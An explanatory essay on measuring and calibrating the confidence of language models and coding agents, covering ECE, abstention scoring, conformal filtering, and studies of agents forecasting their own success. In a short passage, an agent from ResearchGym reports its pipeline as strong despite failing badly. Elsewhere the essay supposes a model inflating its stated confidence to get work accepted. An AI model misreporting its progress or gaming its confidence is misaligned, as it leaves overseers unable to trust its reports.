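Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. A perfectly calibrated model can also do worse than this. For example, one that was right half the time and always stated 50% would score 0.25. But no calibrated forecaster can score above 0.25 on average, so Flash-Lite's result does show miscalibration.

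Most other studies report the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, and then calculate

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |average confidence − share correct|

where *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* the total. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the usual warning that a low ECE doesn't guarantee discrimination. The base-rate forecaster, for example, has an ECE of zero.

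### When should a model decline to answer?

An operator can use a calibrated confidence to decide when a model should answer "I don't know." Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3, and no answer earns 0. At confidence *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

which is positive only if *p* is above 75%. At 80% confidence an answer is worth 0.2 points on average, and at 60% it loses 0.6. This is the cost rule for alarms applied to answers.

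Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose putting such a rule in the instructions of ordinary tests. For a threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*). (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to 67%.)

Their reason is that most tests reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. On such a test, a model that is sure of 60 answers out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance on each of the others would get 70 right on average if it guessed and 60 if it abstained. Under the −3 rule, it would average −20 points by guessing and score 60 by abstaining. Developers who tune models for the usual tests are therefore likely to train them to guess.

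The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures a "hallucination rate" on its AA-Omniscience test. This is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort.

Accuracy rose only modestly at the same time, so the drop suggests that developers have considerable control over guessing. But a low hallucination rate doesn't make a model better overall. Suppose one model answers 80 questions in 100 correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, while another answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest. The first has a hallucination rate of 50% and the second 10%, yet under the −3 rule the first scores 50 points and the second 22.

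As with alarms, the rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. A model that assigns 80% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time will answer questions it should decline.

### Conformal methods for language models

Split conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out cases to build intervals, can be adapted to text. For a multiple-choice question, it produces a set of answers instead of an interval. Developers take 99 questions with known answers and record, for each, 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct option. For 90% coverage, they use the 90th smallest of these scores. If that score is 0.92, the set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 8%. A model that gives four options 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% would return the first two. If it gives each about 25%, it returns all four, which meets the coverage guarantee but doesn't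 rule out any options.

For a long answer, developers can split the text into separate claims, give each a confidence, and keep only those above a cutoff. To set the cutoff, they can grade 99 answers and record the highest confidence given to a false claim in each. The cutoff is the 90th smallest of these values. After this filtering, a new answer has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims. If the confidences don't separate true claims from false ones well, the cutoff will be high and the software will delete most of the true claims too.

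As with engines, the 90% is an average over cases like those used for calibration, so coverage can still be poor on hard questions. What counts as false depends on the graders' judgments. The guarantee covers one answer per question and doesn't extend to a whole conversation, because each reply changes what the user asks next. For an agent, developers would have to treat an entire task as one case, just as an entire engine counts as one case.

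*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that such a procedure only adds calibration from outside, because the model itself has no natural way to decline to answer. That is true, but it is a weak objection on safety grounds, because a crack-growth model for a bearing doesn't calibrate itself either, and a correct interval helps an operator whether it comes from the model or from a separate procedure.

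### Agents that forecast their own success

Predicting whether an agent will finish a long task without failing is AI's closest equivalent to an RUL forecast. Forecasters can update the prediction as the task proceeds.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 programming tasks graded pass or fail by hidden tests. A second agent, built on the same model as the first, estimated the chance of success before the attempt, during it, and after seeing the finished code. It could read files but couldn't run anything. In one variant, it had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

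| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast before | Forecast after | After a bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.77. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.64, so the forecasts barely separated successes from failures. Forecasts made before the attempt did this slightly better than ordinary forecasts made after it. The difference was within the margin of error but was in the same direction for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one case, the forecast rose from 45% to 82% after the reviewer saw the code, but the code failed.

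A good RUL forecast improves as the failure approaches, but these forecasts mostly didn't. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell slightly more on successful attempts than on failed ones. Gemini's forecasts did get better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones later on, with the AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

The drift went the other way in an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), which asked ten models for a forecast after every tool call on 499 programming tasks. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. One difference is that these agents judged their own work in progress, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent do the judging and prompted it to look for signs of confusion. The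 direction of the drift may depend more on the set-up than on the state of the task.

Barkan and colleagues also tested how overconfidence affects decisions. They offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, so a contract was worth taking only if the chance of success was above 50%. The models chose roughly rationally given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Some models, including several Claude Sonnet versions, learned from earlier losses to accept fewer contracts and made much more money, though they hardly got better at predicting which tasks they could do.

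Overconfidence was also severe in research mathematics. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). An audit found that 87 were clearly stated and still open. For those 87, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it settled nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, compared with 0.093 for a constant forecast of 10.3%.

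Part of this gap comes from selecting problems with high forecasts, since many of those forecasts will be too high. The nine successes were also not independent, because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. Still, the ranking would have helped a mathematician decide which problems to try first, because the model settled four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and five of the other 70.

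### Why step reliability doesn't simply multiply

It is tempting to forecast a long task from the reliability of its steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and every step has to succeed, the chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A 90% chance of completing the task would require about 99.9% reliability at each step. At 98.5% per step the chance is 22%, and at 99.5% it is 61%, so an error of half a percentage point in the step-level confidence would make the task forecast nearly useless.

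But the steps aren't independent, because tasks differ in difficulty and errors cluster in the harder ones. Suppose half of all tasks have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but an agent would complete about 53% of the tasks instead of 37%.

Agents can also repair mistakes. If an agent notices and fixes nine errors out of ten, a 1% error rate per step leaves only 0.1% uncorrected, and the chance of success rises to 90%. But an early mistake can undermine all the later steps. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to improve a learning algorithm. The agent reported that its pipeline was in a strong state when the average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the method it was supposed to beat. It had committed to an approach early and blamed poor results on the settings or on too little training. Each later step may have been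 done competently, but on an approach that could not succeed.

It is often unclear which of an agent's steps are correct. Hathidara (2026) points out in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that many different actions can lead to the goal, so only the final outcome gives a reliable label. Developers should therefore calibrate the forecast for the whole task directly, without building it up from the steps.

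### Fitting confidence to outcomes

The simplest way to calibrate a model's confidence is to leave the model unchanged and adjust the confidence it states. Platt scaling does this by fitting an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to observed success. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to the forecasts GPT made after attempting each task, and the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. An error that low is unlikely on new tasks. With 100 tasks and a 35% success rate, even perfectly calibrated forecasts would typically be off by about 4 percentage points by chance, so the researchers probably fitted and scored the curve on the same tasks.

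Such a curve also cannot improve the ranking, because it moves the forecasts without changing their order. With an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected forecasts have to stay fairly close to 35% for every task. An operator would know not to trust the 73% figure but would still have little information about which code to check.

Hathidara trained the agent itself. At each step, a small 7-billion-parameter model stated its chance of eventually finishing a household task in a text game. Training rewarded it with 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated chance and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a lower Brier score earned a higher reward. The ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the agent still completed about a fifth of its tasks.

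Much of that improvement came from the agent's average confidence moving closer to the base rate. It fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Failed attempts run longer, so they account for most of the steps. The agent also became somewhat better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts after training, compared with 49% before.

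Hathidara then separated two abilities that a single AUROC combines, which are telling hard tasks from easy ones and telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. The gain came from telling hard tasks from easy ones. Training produced no detectable improvement in telling attempts apart on the household tasks, though it did help during the first three steps of another text game. In prognostics terms, the agent had mostly learned fleet statistics for each type of task rather than the condition of the individual unit.

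### The objection that AI does not wear out

Answering questions doesn't change a model's parameters, so there is no reason to expect more errors from an old copy than from a new one. If prognostics means tracking damage toward a threshold, as engineers do with equations for crack growth, then the model itself has no damage to track.

An attempt at a task can deteriorate, however. A wrong edit or a false assumption stays in the agent's working record and affects later steps, as in the case from *ResearchGym*. The mid-task forecasts of Kaddour and colleagues and the same-task comparisons of Hathidara both suggest that forecasters can't yet assess this kind of damage well, though the first study used only 100 tasks and the second used a small, old model. The objection therefore counts heavily against forecasts of when a particular attempt will fail, but much less against calibration, which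 requires only forecasts and outcomes. Engineers also calculate failure rates for parts that fail at a constant rate without wear.

Another objection is that AI has no agreed failure threshold. Kaddour and colleagues chose programming because tests determine whether the code works, and they acknowledge that calibration becomes ill-defined for creative work. Developers can address this by defining narrow events, such as "the code fails its tests," "the agent changes a file outside its folder" or "a quoted figure isn't in the cited document." Thresholds for machines are also partly conventions, such as the wind turbine's index of 1. But a calibrated forecast of a narrow event leaves out other problems, such as poor design in code that passes every test.

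Open-ended answers also need a grader. Nakkiran and colleagues used another language model to decide which long answers meant the same thing, and developers often use one to judge correctness too. If a grader misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, answers that are right 99% of the time will appear right only 94% of the time, so developers can't confirm very high confidence with a grader less reliable than the model.

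Training can change the confidence a language model reports, an objection that does not arise for a gearbox. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* argues that a stated percentage is only more generated text, and reflects how people express confidence rather than how often the model is right. Some evidence counts against the strong form of this claim. In Barkan and colleagues' contracts, the stated numbers predicted the models' decisions well. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that calibration training turned most of a model's confident errors into low-confidence ones without making its reasoning less accurate. Its analysis of the model's activations suggests that the uncertainty signal was already in the model and that training brought it out.

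The same result shows that training can easily change how well a model's stated confidence is calibrated, so another round with a different reward can make it worse, as the post-trained models in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments suggest. A correction curve fitted before an update may be wrong after it. A model might also state higher confidence when a high number gets its work accepted, and a curve fitted to test results would not correct for that. It is safer for developers to treat the stated percentage like a reading from an uncalibrated sensor, comparing it with outcomes before relying on it and repeating the comparison for each model version and type of task.

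This requires many graded tasks. If developers collect 100 independent tasks on which an agent stated about 70% confidence, they can estimate the true success rate to within about 9 percentage points, which is enough to expose the errors in the table above. To show with 95% confidence that answers marked 99.9% are correct at least that often, they would need about 3,000 such answers in a row without a mistake.
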